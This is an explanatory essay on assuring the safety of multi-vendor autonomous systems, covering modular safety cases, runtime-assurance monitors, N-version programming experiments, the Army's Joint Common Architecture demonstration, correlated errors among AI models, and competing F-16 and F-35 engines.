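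Learned components pose a different problem, because nobody can write down their input conditions. A vendor can say that its neural network finds pedestrians "in daylight on dry roads", but the network may still miss one in those conditions. No known formula separates the images it handles well from the rest. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* cites recent work that defines such interfaces by data. This is reasonable, but good results on an agreed set of images support only an estimate of how often the network will fail on similar images. The integrator still has to judge whether the images on the road will be similar.

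### Eighty-one vehicles

Suppose a vehicle has four module slots, for perception, prediction, planning and control, and three vendors compete for each. The buyer can then assemble 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 different vehicles. A fourth vendor in just one slot adds 27 more. If each of the original twelve modules has two software versions in service, the number rises to 1,296. Testing the original 81 one at a time, for two weeks each, would take about three years.

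If hazards arise only between two modules at a time, nine well-chosen vehicles are enough to pair every vendor's module with every module in the other slots. Testing for hazards that involve three modules at once takes at least 27 vehicles. The tests must also create the conditions that expose a fault. At 5 m/s, for instance, the time-stamp error amounts to only 2.5 metres, so a planner that leaves a 3-metre gap would pass.

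With contracts, the integrator could instead check each of the twelve modules against a shared interface specification, and each new module would add only one check. This is the engineering benefit expected of open interfaces, and it would lower the recertification cost that keeps buyers with their old suppliers. But an ambiguity in the shared specification then affects many vehicles at once. The faulty perception module appears in 27 of the 81 vehicles, and all 27 have the fault if every planner reads the timestamp as the capture time.

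### Safety cases in modules

A safety case for each combination would be just as impractical. In *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (2001), Tim Kelly of the University of York considered aircraft whose functions share a set of computers. He wrote that justifying every configuration would be "infeasibly expensive" for all but small systems, while justifying only one would lose the flexibility that made the design attractive.

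Kelly proposed dividing the safety case itself into modules. Each module lists the claims it supports, the evidence and operating conditions behind them, and the claims it relies on other modules to support. Two modules fit together if one supports the claims the other relies on and their evidence and conditions don't contradict each other. For example, the planner's module might include the claim that the car stops short of any obstacle whose reported distance is correct at the stamped time, and rely on the perception vendor's module to support the accuracy of that distance. A separate argument has to show that components sharing a computer cannot interfere with one another.

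The Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium of British defence firms, tried this on a real aircraft with funding from the UK Ministry of Defence. *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification* (Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, 2007) describes how the group built a modular software safety case for a mission computer alongside the conventional one. The group recorded what each software element guaranteed and what it depended on, and linked these into chains. A supplier could then argue for its own component's guarantees without knowing who would satisfy its dependencies, while the prime contractor concentrated on how the components fitted together.

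The group wanted to reduce the cost of recertification. It found that recertifying a change often cost as much as the original certification or more, because the cost depended on the size of the whole system rather than the size of the change. The trial showed that a modular safety case was feasible, but the process for using one to recertify changes was still under development, and Fenn and colleagues asserted the saving but did not demonstrate it. Jaradat and colleagues later applied the process to a fuel-level system in Scania trucks and found that it lacked detailed guidance on tracing the effects of a change.

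A larger European project, AMASS, aimed to show that reusing earlier results could cut recertification costs by 40 per cent. Its 29 partners tried their tools in 11 industrial case studies between 2016 and 2019. De la Vara, Parra and colleagues, in *AMASS*, say that achievement varied among the cases, and CORDIS's *Architecture-driven, Multi-concern and Seamless Assurance and Certification of Cyber-Physical Systems* says that the project quantified its results, but neither gives the saving. Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, reviewing methods for keeping safety cases up to date, describe industrial practice as still manual, error-prone and expensive. The evidence supports modular safety cases as a workable way to organise an argument, but it doesn't yet show how much money or time they save. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) found little empirical evidence of what safety cases of any kind deliver.

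Some researchers doubt that such arguments can be combined at all. Cassano, Grigorova and colleagues point out in *Is Current Incremental Safety Assurance Sound?* (2015) that new information can overturn a safety argument, whereas mathematical proofs remain valid when combined. For example, an argument that a car's brakes are adequate may fail when combined with another supplier's argument for longer-lasting tyres made of harder rubber.

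Their main example is General Motors' ignition switch, which led to the recall of 2.6 million cars. The switch could slip from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving, which cut the engine and could disable the airbags. Cassano and colleagues think the airbag software's requirements probably treated a car in "accessory" as parked, which would make it sensible to turn the airbags off. If so, a change to a small mechanical part undermined a software assumption that the switch's engineers had no obvious reason to examine.

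They conclude that engineers should trace the effects of each change through the whole system, and they recommend explicit safety cases and conditions much like Kelly's. That brings them closer to the Working Group than their criticism suggests, but the two still disagree about how much to recheck. The Working Group wanted to recheck only the guarantees and dependencies that a change affects. If the contracts are complete, this finds everything a wider review would. But if nobody wrote down that "accessory" means "parked", only the wider review could catch the fault.

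### A guard for software that nobody can verify

Runtime assurance, by contrast, requires little trust in the new module. Its standard form is the Simplex architecture, which has four parts. An advanced controller does the normal work and may be too complex to verify. A backup controller is simple and can only bring the vehicle to safety. A monitor checks how close the vehicle is to a safety limit, and a switch selects which controller's commands take effect. ASTM International's standard F3269 describes this kind of arrangement for aircraft.

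In the car, the advanced controller is the planner, and the backup can only brake at 8 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. On every cycle, the monitor measures the distance to the obstacle with its own radar and calculates how far the car would travel before stopping if the backup took over now. At 20 m/s this is 4 metres for the delay plus 25 metres of braking, or 29 metres. The switch lets the planner's commands through while the obstacle is farther away than that, and otherwise gives the backup control of the brakes.

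Suppose the buyer has fitted the faulty perception module, so the planner starts braking at 4.5 m/s² with 34 metres left. The car is still moving at nearly 17 m/s when it reaches the monitor's limit, about 21 metres from the obstacle. The backup then brakes and stops the car about 2 metres short of the obstacle, whether or not anyone has found the time-stamp error.

Aircraft already use this idea. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents fighter jets from flying into the ground. Its backup is a predefined roll and pull-up. One way to justify such a system is to verify the monitor, switch and backup thoroughly in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup. In one of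 its case studies, neural networks controlling groups of F-16s sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) applies the approach to systems built from components and also uses monitors to check during operation that the components' contracts hold. In the car, such a monitor could compare each reported distance with the radar's reading for the stamped time and flag the 10-metre gap at the first obstacle, before the planner's mistake became dangerous.

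With such a guard, a buyer could change the planner every few months while the monitor, switch and backup keep their approval. But that approval holds only if the monitor has independent information and the backup's assumptions are true. If the monitor used the faulty module's reports instead of its own radar, it would take over only about 4 metres from the obstacle, and the car would hit it at about 9 m/s, hardly slower than with no monitor. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s² of braking, the backup could not stop the car in time even if it took over at 21 metres.

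Runtime assurance also covers only dangers that engineers can express as a limit and that some simple action can avoid, such as flying into the ground. It can't catch a system misidentifying a fishing boat as a warship, because no simple calculation reveals the mistake. The simple action can also be dangerous itself, since a car that stops suddenly on a motorway can cause a crash. A cautious monitor that intervenes too often wastes performance that the buyer paid for, which creates pressure to relax its limits.

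The trusted parts can fail as well. On the YFQ-42A, the autopilot's job is roughly to keep the mission software's commands within the aircraft's limits, and the April crash came from the autopilot. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats runtime assurance as a complement to design, testing and verification, none of which can guarantee that a system with learned parts will meet only situations its makers anticipated.

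### When the interfaces disappear

Many car developers are now removing the interfaces that this theory is meant to control. In an end-to-end driving system, engineers train a neural network to turn sensor data into a planned path, instead of joining separate perception, prediction and planning modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that such systems are displacing modular pipelines as the main engineering and commercial strategy, and predicts that broad sales of supervised versions will begin in 2026 and 2027. Some designs, such as UniAD, keep recognisable stages but train them together, according to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025). Others have no explicit perception stage.

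This removes the time-stamp error between perception and planning, because no stamp passes between them. A network that always receives images half a second old can learn to allow for the delay. But the sensors still have an interface with the network. If the owner fits a camera that takes 0.2 seconds longer to deliver its images, then at 20 m/s the network will place obstacles 4 metres too far away. The original delay may not be documented anywhere, because the network learned it from the training data.

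With three vendors offering complete stacks, the buyer has three systems to assess instead of 81, and each vendor is responsible for its whole stack. But the buyer can no longer combine one firm's perception with another's planning, or test perception separately at the boundary between them. When the car brakes late, it is therefore harder to tell whether the system missed the obstacle or planned badly. A fix may require retraining the whole network, after which evidence about its earlier behaviour may no longer apply.

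*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that the public evidence for end-to-end driving systems consists mostly of benchmark results, with few formal guarantees, and expects practical versions to need runtime monitors. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies a structured safety case to an end-to-end system, so a system without internal interfaces can still have an organised safety argument. But without those interfaces, outside vendors compete mainly to supply the entire stack, the sensors or the monitor. The same could happen in a military aircraft if a vendor replaced the mission software with a single learned model while the autopilot stayed separate. The Air Force could still exchange that model for a rival's, but it would need the vendor to replace a weak part of it.

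## Controlled experiments: one specification, several makers

Replacing one vendor's software with a rival's does little for safety if the rival has made the same mistakes. Engineers can look for shared mistakes in a laboratory by giving several makers the same specification and running their products on the same inputs. These experiments can also show whether a specification tells an outside firm enough to build a module that fits. They cannot show how often vehicles crash in service, because the software runs only in the laboratory.

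The best-known of these experiments tested N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of the same program and the system uses the majority output. Powell, Arlat and colleagues trace the idea of checking one computation against a different one to a nineteenth-century analysis of Charles Babbage's mechanical computers. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, meaning that one version's failure does not make another's more likely, at least two versions fail together on about three inputs in a million. An air force relies on the same assumption when it buys two firms' products and expects one to keep working when the other fails.

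### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read up to 100 radar points, checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fitted inside a given circle, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests.

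The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already run several million tests. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results differed from the reference. Six programs never failed, and the average program failed 702 times. Even the worst program, which failed 9,656 times, passed more than 99 per cent of its tests.

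If program *i* fails with probability *pᵢ* and failures are independent, the probability that none fails on a given test is *P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₂₇). The probability that exactly one fails is *P*₁ = *P*₀ × Σ *pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*), so the probability that two or more fail is 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. With the failure rates that Knight and Leveson measured, this predicts about 126 tests in a million on which two or more programs fail. They counted 1,255. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

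Copying doesn't seem to explain this, since the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, 3,000 miles apart. Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as zero. Even the most experienced real-time programmer wrote a program with several faults that others shared.

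Voting still helped a great deal. The published counts imply that three programs chosen at random, deciding by majority, would fail on about 37 tests in a million, compared with 702 for an average program alone. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about one. Assuming independence would therefore have overstated the improvement more than thirtyfold.

These programs were short, at most about a thousand lines, and they all did the same job. In a mixed vehicle, each vendor's module does a different job, so the experiment doesn't show whether the modules will fit together. It is more relevant to a mixed fleet, a backup that one firm builds for another's product, or a buyer comparing rivals.

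### What survived the dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that Knight and Leveson had used a casual process and student programmers, and that stricter development would have removed most of the shared faults. The method described in Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, includes rules on communication and isolation between teams, intended to make their work as independent as possible.

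Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), answered that they had isolated their programmers in the same way as UCLA. They pointed out that UCLA's researchers had counted faults in the code instead of failures on the same input. Two different faults can make two programs fail together. By their account, UCLA's 64-page specification also dictated algorithms and data structures, which left the teams less room to differ than their own six-page one did. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later ran the same kind of test on 20 other programs, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, and again rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently.

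Knight and Leveson seem to have had the stronger case in this exchange, but Bishop (1995), a less partisan reviewer, gave a reason in *Review of Software Design Diversity* to think that their example exaggerated the problem. He noted that the anti-missile program combined many conditions with "or". If an output is "yes" whenever any one of several conditions holds, a fault that wrongly turns one condition to "yes" changes the output only when all the others are "no". Unrelated faults in two versions therefore show up on the same inputs. If the correct output is "no" on one input in twenty, such faults coincide twenty times as often as independence predicts. Bishop thought the example might be close to a worst case. But the NASA programs had little of this logic, and shared faults limited the gains there too.

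Eckhardt and Lee gave a more general explanation. They showed that versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent when some inputs are harder than others for every team. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, each version fails on a random tenth of those, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in a thousand. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in a million inputs, but they do so about 100 times because all the failures are in the same 1 per cent. Later work showed that two versions can also fail together less often than if their failures were independent, provided their teams use methods that make different inputs hard. So a buyer gains more from a second supplier if it works differently from the first.

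Experiments with stricter methods reduced shared faults but did not eliminate them. Bishop reports that a trio of versions failed about 13 times less often than a single version in a study by the University of Iowa and Rockwell. He reports only a fourfold improvement for the NASA programs, although figures Knight and Leveson quoted in 1990 imply about thirtyfold. Between 60 and 80 per cent of the NASA trios masked every failure, while a tenth cut failures by a fifth or less.

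Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, concluded that diversity increases reliability somewhat, that experts disagree about how much, and that assessors have to measure the dependence between versions instead of assuming there is none. This dependence is hard to measure when failures are rare. A manufacturer with two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours cannot simply multiply the rates and claim one failure in ten billion hours.

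The case for diverse suppliers looks stronger when the buyer compares their programs to find faults before the system enters service. In Knight and Leveson's data, a randomly chosen program fails about 702 of a million tests, and a second randomly chosen program fails only about 13 of those 702. Comparing the two programs' answers would therefore expose about 98 per cent of the first program's failures, without anyone working out the correct answers beforehand. The comparison would miss faults that both programs share, and ordinary testing may miss those too.

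Shared faults often start in the specification. Bishop describes a German experiment in which the specification caused 12 of 104 faults at first, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. In another experiment, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each built a nuclear reactor protection program, and every fault found by comparing the programs came from omissions or ambiguities in the requirements. Five of these faults occurred in only one program, because the teams had read the text differently, and two occurred in a pair of programs. Comparing several makers' programs can thus expose an unclear specification, but it gives false reassurance when the makers misread it in the same way.

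### One component for undisclosed systems

A mixed vehicle also needs modules that work in a system their makers may not know well. The US Army tested this in its Joint Common Architecture Demonstration, part of the research for a new family of helicopters. Honeywell and a joint team from Sikorsky and Boeing each built a component that works out which reports from a helicopter's sensors concern the same object. For example, if a radar and a laser warning receiver both detect one threat, the pilot should see one threat instead of two.

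In its 2014 call for bids, *Joint Multi-Role Technology Demonstrator (JMR TD) Joint Common Architecture Demonstration (JCA Demo)*, the U.S. Army expected to spend $800,000 on all the contracts combined. It planned to install each firm's component on more than one computer system in the Army's laboratory and run the same scenario on all of them. It wanted to learn about the process, not to find the better product. The firms had to follow FACE, a standard for portable software on military aircraft, and they received most of the interface requirements as a data model, a structured description of the information the component would exchange.

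The Army did not tell the firms which systems would host their software. According to *Joint Common Architecture Demonstration Lessons Learned* (Boydston, Cunningham and Warpinski, 2015), a paper on Honeywell's experience, the Army also tightly controlled contact between the developers and the integrator. It wanted to find out whether the documents alone were enough to define an interchangeable component.

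The Sikorsky-Boeing team's paper of the same name (Wigginton, DuBois and colleagues, 2015) reports that the FACE standard let the team move both the component and its test software onto each system. The team also found that the standard's way of passing data added no delay that would matter to a safety-critical application. The data model caused more trouble because it needed much more detail than the government had first supplied.

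A component can therefore run on an unfamiliar computer and still misinterpret the data it receives there. This account comes from a participant, but it is more persuasive than most accounts of successful integration because it also reports a problem. It does not show that two firms have more trouble than one, because nobody in the demonstration built the same component with unrestricted access to the integrator for comparison.

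The demonstration also provided little evidence about approval for flight. The Army treated the component as laboratory software with no airworthiness requirement, at the lowest of aviation's five assurance levels. It asked the firms to list what would have to change in a safety-critical version, but did not measure how long it would take to show that a new combination was safe.

### Predicting the problems on paper

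While the firms worked, analysts from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and the company Adventium Labs tried to predict the integration problems. They used virtual integration, building a formal model of the combined system and checking it before the real parts were joined. The model records what each component sends to which others, how often and in what form. Building it is much like writing an assume-guarantee contract. Boydston, Feiler and colleagues report in *Joint Common Architecture (JCA) Demonstration Architecture Centric Virtual Integration Process (ACVIP) Shadow* (2015) that the analysts found many defects while building the model, before running any analysis tool.

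*Potential System Integration Issues in the Joint Multi-Role (JMR) Joint Common Architecture* (Feiler and Hudak, 2015) lists the institute's findings, including a mismatch in how the fusion component would get its data. In the Army's documents, the component requested data from the host system, which then replied. But one contractor's design summary described software that received data as they arrived, without requesting them. If each side had built what it assumed, the host would have waited for a request while the component waited for data.

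The documents also had no shared dictionary. They gave the host's data service four different names, and readers could not always tell whether two terms meant the same thing. One document called for awareness of objects within 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres), and another called for 25 kilometres. A requirement to process 50 sensor reports "within one second" had three reasonable readings, including one batch of 50 every second and a batch of five every tenth of a second.

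The host also had to check for stale data, but no document specified how old stale data was, whether to measure age from the sensor's time stamp or from the data's arrival, or whose clock to use. Nearly the same ambiguity made the driverless car in the earlier example brake too late, but here it appeared in real requirements for a system meant to warn pilots of missiles and obstacles.

The response-time limit was clearly written, but the design could hardly meet it. The host had to deliver the combined picture to its users within 1.6 seconds of a threat appearing. Feiler and Hudak estimated the main delays, assuming the fusion component ran once a second and the other software ten times a second.

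| Step | Longest delay (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Host waits to read the sensor | 0.1 |
| Host converts the sensor's data | 0.1 |
| Fusion component waits for its next turn | 0.9 |
| Fusion component processes the data | 1.0 |
| Host waits to collect the result | 0.1 |
| Total | 2.2 |

If the fusion component starts just as new data arrive, the 0.9 seconds disappear and the total drops to 1.3. But the component must also request its data in three successive steps, which adds 0.3 seconds and brings the total to 1.6, exactly the limit. Boydston and colleagues concluded that the design could barely meet the requirement even in the best circumstances. A missile flying at 600 metres per second covers 960 metres in 1.6 seconds and 1,320 metres in 2.2. Tests of the fusion software alone would not have revealed this timing problem.

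A separate safety analysis looked for hazards in how the parts interacted. One was that a sensor could write new data to the host while the fusion component was reading them. The component might then receive a mixture of old and new data, and the pilot might see a threat that did not exist or miss a real one.

### How many predictions came true

The analysts reported about 85 findings, 70 from the requirements and 15 from timing. When Boydston and colleagues wrote their paper in May 2015, the vendors had found some of the same problems independently, and the host system's team had confirmed several. The team had dismissed others because it had already changed the requirements without the analysts knowing. Several more still awaited integration testing. Boydston and colleagues promised a full comparison later but did not say how many findings were in each group.

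*Architecture Centric Virtual Integration Process (ACVIP) Shadow Effort* (Boydston, 2015) reports 86 "potential issues" as of October 2015. According to the same slides, there was no good measure of the method's effectiveness, the tools were immature, and the analysts lacked complete information and had to make many assumptions. Estimating how well the method predicts problems would also require knowing how many of the predicted problems appeared in the laboratory and how many appeared there that nobody had predicted.

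The separation between the analysts and the developers was also imperfect. Boydston and colleagues say it was important that neither the vendors nor the integrator learn of the findings, so that the Army could see whether the predicted problems appeared on their own. But Feiler and Hudak say that the institute presented a summary of the issues at both contractors' kickoff meetings in July 2014, and that the teams discussed many of them then and later. A problem that never appeared may have been a false alarm, or the warning may have prevented it. The exercise is therefore a weak test of prediction, but it is still good evidence that the documents were ambiguous, since anyone can check that two distances in them conflict without a laboratory result.

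Engineers at a single firm could have settled many of these questions by talking to each other, but the Army had deliberately restricted such talk. With only one supplier, however, that supplier's reading of an unclear sentence might have become the real standard without anyone noticing until a rival tried to replace the component years later. A second vendor is therefore useful even if the buyer never installs its product, provided that somebody compares the two readings and corrects the text.

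The Army later ran a larger version of the exercise, with three teams of integrators instead of one. *Strength in architecture* (Wigginton and Jacobs, 2018) described it as a test of whether related programmes could share one approach to architecture. Hunt, whose company Skayl served as the architect, reported in *US Army's Mission System Architecture Demonstration (MSAD)* (2021) that firms commonly build data models for a single use, to meet a requirement or pass a conformance check, which suggests that the weakness of 2015 persisted. Hunt's lessons cover communication, training and design practice but include no fault counts, so they cannot show whether the process produced safer combinations.

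### Rival AI models and the same wrong answers

Writing the same software several times used to be too expensive for most projects. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that AI models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people have begun to experiment with many programs written to one specification. Sometimes the versions already exist, as Regehr points out on his blog for compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. A competitive market in autonomy software would also supply ready-made versions, paid for by firms hoping to win the contract.

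Knight and Leveson's question therefore extends to whether AI models from different firms make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a task screening job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their makers and architectures differed.

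Knight and Leveson counted how often programs failed on the same input, whether or not their wrong answers matched, while the 60 per cent figure measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The second figure matters most to a buyer that looks for faults by comparing products, because the comparison cannot detect identical wrong answers. Because the stronger models' errors are correlated, a competition that selects the most accurate product from each of two firms may also select two products that fail alike.

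Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They found that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models improve, even after adjusting for the agreement expected when two accurate models are both usually right. They were mainly concerned with using one AI model to check another, which an integrator might also do to assess a vendor's software.

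Exam questions are very different from driving, and the closest evidence on perception is older. *Beyond Accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared the errors of neural networks that classify images and found them remarkably consistent across architectures. The networks' errors matched those of human observers only slightly more often than chance. However, these networks had learned from the same public collection of photographs, while rival car makers train on their own recordings. The errors of the car makers' systems might differ more, or the same rare situations might be missing from all their data. Companies keep their driving models private, so outsiders cannot easily test rival products on the same images.

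A buyer with access to two firms' perception modules could test whether they fail on the same scenes. It might run both on 10,000 difficult scenes of pedestrians at dusk and count the pedestrians that both missed. If each missed 100 and the misses were independent, they would share about one. If they shared 40, the second module would be a poor backup for the first in those conditions, however different the two companies were. A module that used radar instead of a camera might share fewer misses, even if it came from the same company as the first.

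The count would apply only to those scenes. To turn it into an accident rate, the buyer would also need to know how often such scenes occur on the road, how often a missed pedestrian is in the car's path, and whether the car would detect the pedestrian in a later image in time.

An integrator could test a draft interface document in a similar way, by asking several AI models to implement it and looking for places where their programs disagree. This would cost far less than hiring two helicopter makers. If one program requested data and another waited for the data to be sent, the text would need correcting. But if every program treated "time stamp" as the time of capture when the author meant the time of output, the programs would agree and the test would miss the misunderstanding.

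## Statistical studies of competition, outsourcing and quality

Accident records, warranty claims and inspection results can show how often products fail in use, which laboratory experiments cannot. But buyers and makers chose the arrangements that researchers compare, so a difference between two groups of products may have several causes.

The US Air Force's F-16 fighter has one engine, so an engine failure can easily destroy the aircraft. Early F-16s used Pratt & Whitney's F100-PW-200. In 1984 the Air Force decided to divide future orders between an improved Pratt & Whitney engine and General Electric's F110, and for the next decade the two firms competed every year for the larger share.

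Class A is the Air Force's category for its most serious accidents. In 2009 it covered accidents that caused a death, a permanent total disability, the loss of an aircraft or at least $1 million of damage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's Flying Mishap Rate Is Down*. The following rates of engine-related Class A accidents are from Air Force figures to June 2021.

| Engine | Maker | Period | Accidents per 100,000 engine flight hours |
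|---|---|---|---|
| F100-PW-200 | Pratt & Whitney | Before the competition | 1.84 |
| F100-PW-220 | Pratt & Whitney | Competition | 0.96 |
| F110-GE-100 | General Electric | Competition | 0.99 |
| F110-GE-129 | General Electric | Competition, later version | 0.76 |

The difference is large in practice. Bolkcom (2006), in *Proposed Termination of Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) F136 Alternate Engine*, a report for the US Congress, counted 80 engine-related Class A accidents on F-16s between 1990 and 2004, a rate of 1.31 per 100,000 flight hours. That implies about 400,000 flight hours a year. With that much flying, there would be about seven such accidents a year at the old engine's rate and about four at the F100-PW-220's.

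Pratt & Whitney, the established supplier, made both the worst engine in the table and one of the better ones, so finding a better firm was not the only reason the Air Force got safer engines. Pratt & Whitney also improved its own product, and the competition may have been the reason.

### What the second engine changed

*The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, a 1993 study by Camm for the research organisation RAND, describes a breakdown in the US Air Force's relationship with its engine supplier, Pratt & Whitney. The F100 entered service in 1974 and soon proved prone to "stall-stagnation", which forced the pilot to shut the engine down and restart it in flight. This was dangerous in the twin-engine F-15 and worse in the single-engine F-16. The Air Force pressed Pratt & Whitney for a remedy, but the two could not agree on who should pay. Meanwhile the Air Force restricted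 how its pilots flew and paid high maintenance bills. The dispute, an example of hold-up, delayed the repair of a known safety fault.

General Electric had lost the contests to power the F-14, F-15 and F-16, and in 1975 it built a demonstration engine with its own money to re-enter the market. The Air Force began funding the engine's development in 1979, partly as a threat to Pratt & Whitney, which resisted intensely. The General Electric engine eliminated the stall-stagnation problem in that programme, and Pratt & Whitney built an improved F100 to compete with it. Both engines reached squadrons in 1986, on schedule and without cost overruns.

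Camm named competition as only one of four reasons for this success. Another was that both firms made limited changes to existing engines, which carried little technical risk. The Air Force's engine office also had experienced managers who knew both contractors well, and its contracts specified how the firms should carry out development more than what they should deliver. A buyer could have the other three with a single supplier.

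Government spending may also explain the F100's improvement. According to Bolkcom, the Pentagon spent more than $376 million developing the F110 and $600 million improving the F100's durability and reliability, and the $600 million might have fixed the F100 without any competitor. But the Air Force had already tried and failed to get the engine fixed by negotiation, and the prospect of losing orders gave Pratt & Whitney a reason to accept terms it had previously refused. The engine record is also a poor test of the up-front-cost model, in which splitting orders among suppliers reduces each one's safety work, because the government paid much of the up-front cost itself.

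The competition may also have helped by producing information. Both firms had to offer warranties, and Camm reported that this forced them to reveal fairly clearly how well they expected their engines to perform. Participants thought the warranties helped the Air Force choose, though they did not think the warranties changed the designs. The help in choosing fits Holmstrom's view that competition among agents is valuable for the information it yields.

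Later technology accounts for some of the improvement too. The F110-GE-129 is a newer version of the F110-GE-100 from the same maker, and its accident rate is about a quarter lower. The rates also depend on what counts as serious damage. Air Force Times' *Fighter accidents rose in 2019 despite overall decline in mishap rates* (2020) reported that newer aircraft cost more to repair after a bird strike or similar damage, so more of their incidents fall into the serious classes. This would make newer engines look worse than they are, but the Pentagon has since raised the cost threshold for Class A, which has the opposite effect.

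The aircraft affects the rate of engine-related accidents at least as much as the engine does. Bolkcom reports 21 engine-related Class A accidents for the F-15 between 1990 and 2004, or 0.64 per 100,000 flight hours. Each F-15 has two engines, so the rate was about 0.32 per 100,000 engine hours, a quarter of the F-16's, although the two fighters used engines from the same families. If one engine fails, an F-15 can usually return on the other. A backup inside the vehicle therefore seems to have reduced serious accidents more than the change from the old engine to the new ones did.

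The best test of competition would compare these engines with single-engine fighters from the same years whose engines had only one supplier. Without that comparison, the record supports only the narrower conclusion that competition helped the Air Force get a fix for a fault it had already identified and could measure. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Thinking About an "Engine War"* (2009) concluded that the main goal had been reliability, not lower prices, and that the Air Force achieved it.

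### The case against a second engine

The dispute resumed when Congress funded a second engine for the F-35 fighter, the F136 from General Electric and Rolls-Royce. Pratt & Whitney already had the contract for the first, the F135. Loren Thompson of the Lexington Institute, a US think tank, argued in *Powering JSF* that competition would "undermine safety rather than bolstering it".

Thompson's statistical evidence came from the F-16. In a chart to June 2007, the F100 had 1.06 engine-related Class A accidents per 100,000 flight hours and the F110 had 1.25, or 18 per cent more. Thompson attributed the difference to the F100 having served first on the twin-engine F-15, where pilots could survive its early faults, while the F110 entered service on the single-engine F-16. The F135 had a similar advantage, since its basic design came from the engine of the twin-engine F-22.

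The chart's listed source is "P&W Rep Reports", apparently meaning Pratt & Whitney, which stood to lose orders to the F136. The figures may still be right, but they are weak evidence for the claim. The chart labels them as averages over six quarters. At its earlier pace, the F-16 fleet would fly about 600,000 hours in that time. If the two engines shared those hours equally, the rates correspond to roughly 3.2 accidents for the F100 and 3.8 for the F110, a difference of less than one accident.

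The figures to 2021 do not fit Thompson's explanation well either. The accident rates of the F100-PW-220 and the F110-GE-100 differ by only 0.03, or about one accident in more than three million flight hours. The F100-PW-200 has the worst record of the four, although it came from the engine family that the F-15 had already broken in.

Thompson's argument about learning is stronger. Engineers discover many faults only in service. Suppose each engine design starts with ten hidden faults, each fault causes one accident before engineers find and fix it, and the fleet flies long enough for all of them to appear. A fleet with one design then has ten accidents, and a fleet with two designs has twenty. Competition would have to halve the faults in each design for the two-design fleet to have as few accidents as the one-design fleet. Upgrades also cost more, since engineers have to develop and test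 each safety improvement twice. Thompson added that the two F-35 engines had to be interchangeable, which could discourage improving one without the other.

The learning argument would apply equally to a mixed fleet with two brands of mission autonomy. It is weaker if the buyer compares the products before they enter service, or if the competing firms have long experience to draw on, as General Electric did when it adapted an engine it had already built for a bomber.

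A mixed fleet also insures against grounding, when commanders stop all flights of a type until they understand a fault. Thompson thought this insurance was worth little, because the Air Force had seen only two fleet-wide engine groundings since 1990. Bolkcom had already countered this kind of argument, noting that the services avoid formal groundings as a matter of policy and that the Marine Corps had grounded 106 Harrier jump jets in July 2000 over a faulty engine bearing. Groundings would also have greater consequences in future, because the F-35 was due to make up most of the US fighter fleet. The Pentagon ended the F136 programme in 2011. When it grounded its F-35s in July 2014 after an engine fire, it had none with a different engine that could keep flying.

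### Parts from outside, parts from inside

Cars offer much larger samples. *How Does Outsourcing Affect Performance Dynamics?* (Novak and Stern, 2008) compared how much of each luxury car's systems the maker produced in-house with the systems' initial performance and later improvement. Outsourced systems performed better at first, but in-house systems improved more over the model's life.

Novak and Stern's explanation resembles contract theory. An outside supplier can offer the newest technology, and the carmaker can tie the supplier's pay to measured results. But a contract cannot cover problems that customers have not yet reported, and the carmaker's own engineers can respond to those without renegotiating.

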